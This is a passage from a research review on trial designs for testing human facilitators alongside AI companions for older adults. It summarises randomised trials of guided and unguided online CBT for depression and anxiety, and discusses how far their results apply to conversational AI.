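| Facilitator alone | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| AI with facilitator | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A two-group trial comparing AI plus a facilitator with usual care would find a four-point benefit in every column, but a care home should respond differently to each. In the first case, it could drop the AI and pay for visits. In the second, it could consider letting people use the AI alone if that was safe. In the third, it would need both the AI and the facilitator.

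For vulnerable users, an ethics board would probably require after-session review and an emergency contact even in the "AI alone" group. The group with a facilitator should have the same review, so that the two AI groups differ only in the facilitator's presence. Someone other than the facilitator should collect the results, because a lonely person may not want to tell a friendly visitor that the visits did not help.

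Such a trial would need about 1,024 people, 256 in each of four groups, to detect a difference of 0.25 standard deviations, the size of Gou and colleagues' pooled effect on depression. This estimate uses a common rule of thumb that comparing two groups takes about 16/d² people in each, where d is the difference in standard deviations. If each person had twelve half-hour sessions, the two groups with a facilitator would take about 3,070 hours of facilitators' time.

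Testing whether the AI helps more when a facilitator is present requires comparing the AI's effect with a facilitator to its effect without one. This estimate combines the random error of four averages instead of two, so the trial needs twice as many people, about 2,050. Residents of one home also share staff and talk to each other, so the trial may need to assign whole homes to each group. With 20 participants per home and an intraclass correlation of 0.05, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95, which nearly doubles the required sample size again.

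An organisation that has already decided to use an AI could run a smaller trial with two groups, AI alone and AI with a facilitator. About 512 people would be enough to detect the same difference if the organisation assigned each person to a group individually. The trial would show what the facilitator adds, but not whether the AI is worth having.

Even the full trial would be too small to show whether facilitators prevent rare but serious harm. If one unsupervised user in 1,000 came to serious harm, a group of 256 would most likely have no cases. Researchers would have to count less serious events, such as uncorrected errors, or introduce mistakes deliberately and see who notices them.

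### Guided and unguided therapy courses

The closest direct comparison in older adults comes from online cognitive behavioural therapy, which teaches people to change the thoughts and habits that maintain depression or anxiety. For Titov, Fogliati and colleagues (2018), in *Treating anxiety and depression in older adults*, 433 Australians aged 60 or over started an eight-week course of five written lessons with automatic reminder emails. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of three levels of support:

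- a telephone interview at the start, then 10 to 15 minutes a week with a psychologist by phone or secure email;
- the interview, then the course alone;
- the course alone, without an interview.

The researchers expected the psychologists' guidance to improve results. Average PHQ-9 scores fell from 10.7 to 4.4 in the guided group, from 10.4 to 4.4 in the group that had only the interview, and from 10.4 to 4.8 in the group that had neither. The guided group's advantage over the group with neither was 0.10 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from 0.33 in favour of guidance to 0.13 against it, so guidance might still have lowered PHQ-9 scores by up to about 1.3 points. The guided group had a small advantage for anxiety at the end of the course (0.26, with an interval of 0.02 to 0.49), but the researchers concluded that, overall, the groups did not differ. The planned weekly contact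 for the 153 people in the guided group totalled 204 to 306 hours.

Few people dropped out. At least 95% of each group answered the questionnaires at the end, and at least 90% did three months later. However, the analysis excluded people who never started: 5 of 158 in the guided group (3%), 7 of 147 in the interview-only group (5%) and 14 of 154 in the group with neither (9%). The numbers are small, but they suggest that human contact may help most in getting people to start.

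*Internet-delivered transdiagnostic psychological treatments for individuals with depression, anxiety or both*, a meta-analysis of courses that treat both conditions together, found no other trial only in older adults. Results for adults in general favour guidance more. Healio's *Guided internet-based CBT more effective for depression than unguided form* (2021) describes a large analysis by Karyotaki and colleagues in which guided courses worked better overall. According to *Internet-Based Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Depression* (2024), a summary of that research, the advantage was greatest for people with moderate to severe depression, while those with mild symptoms did about as well without guidance. This may partly explain the Australian result, since nearly half the participants had mild depression or none, and the researchers had excluded the most severe cases.

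The type of support seems to matter too. In pooled results from 141 randomised trials of online therapy for depression, individual guidance from a therapist worked better than technical help alone, by 0.27 standard deviations, and better than encouragement alone, by 0.19. Automatic messages did about as well as most kinds of human support. When people had spoken to someone before starting, the level of support afterwards made no significant difference. A care worker who helps with the technology and offers encouragement is providing the kinds of support that worked less well than a therapist's guidance.

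Guidance does not always help. Mehta, Nugent and colleagues (2022), in *Internet-delivered cognitive behaviour therapy for chronic health conditions*, randomly assigned 178 adults with long-term illnesses to take a course either with guidance from clinicians or on their own. Similar numbers in each group finished. Unexpectedly, 76.5% of the self-guided group had a clinically significant improvement in depression, compared with 49.2% of the guided group. Several clinicians shared the guidance, so the difference may be due more to changing helpers than to having one.

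Results without any support can be much worse than they were in the older adults' trial. Dear, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Examining an entirely self-guided transdiagnostic internet-delivered intervention ‘in the wild’*, offered a similar five-part course to 390 adults with very few entry requirements. Only 53% completed at least four parts. Depression fell by 21%, compared with 5% on the waiting list. The older adults who took their course without an interview or guidance improved by 54%. The two trials recruited different people and can't be compared directly, but a good result among carefully screened volunteers may not hold when anyone can sign up.

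### How far this applies to conversational AI

Psychologists wrote the therapy courses as fixed lessons and could check them in advance. The guides explained and encouraged, and did not need to correct invented facts. Equal depression scores with and without a guide are therefore no evidence of how many harmful LLM replies a facilitator would correct.

The users were different too. The Australians averaged 66 years old and had applied online, and half had a university education. Only 22 of the 433 were 75 or older. Many of the hospital patients in Paris needed help just to talk to the robot, and people like them might gain far more from a facilitator. But an LLM can answer questions and offer encouragement at any hour, which may leave less for a human guide to add. No trial in these reviews shows which effect is larger.

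The Australians who took the course alone also had some supervision. Psychologists checked their questionnaire scores every week and contacted anyone whose depression had clearly worsened or who reported thinking about self-harm or suicide nearly every day. In that respect, they were more like the people who receive CareCall's check-up calls in Seoul than people who confide in ChatGPT.
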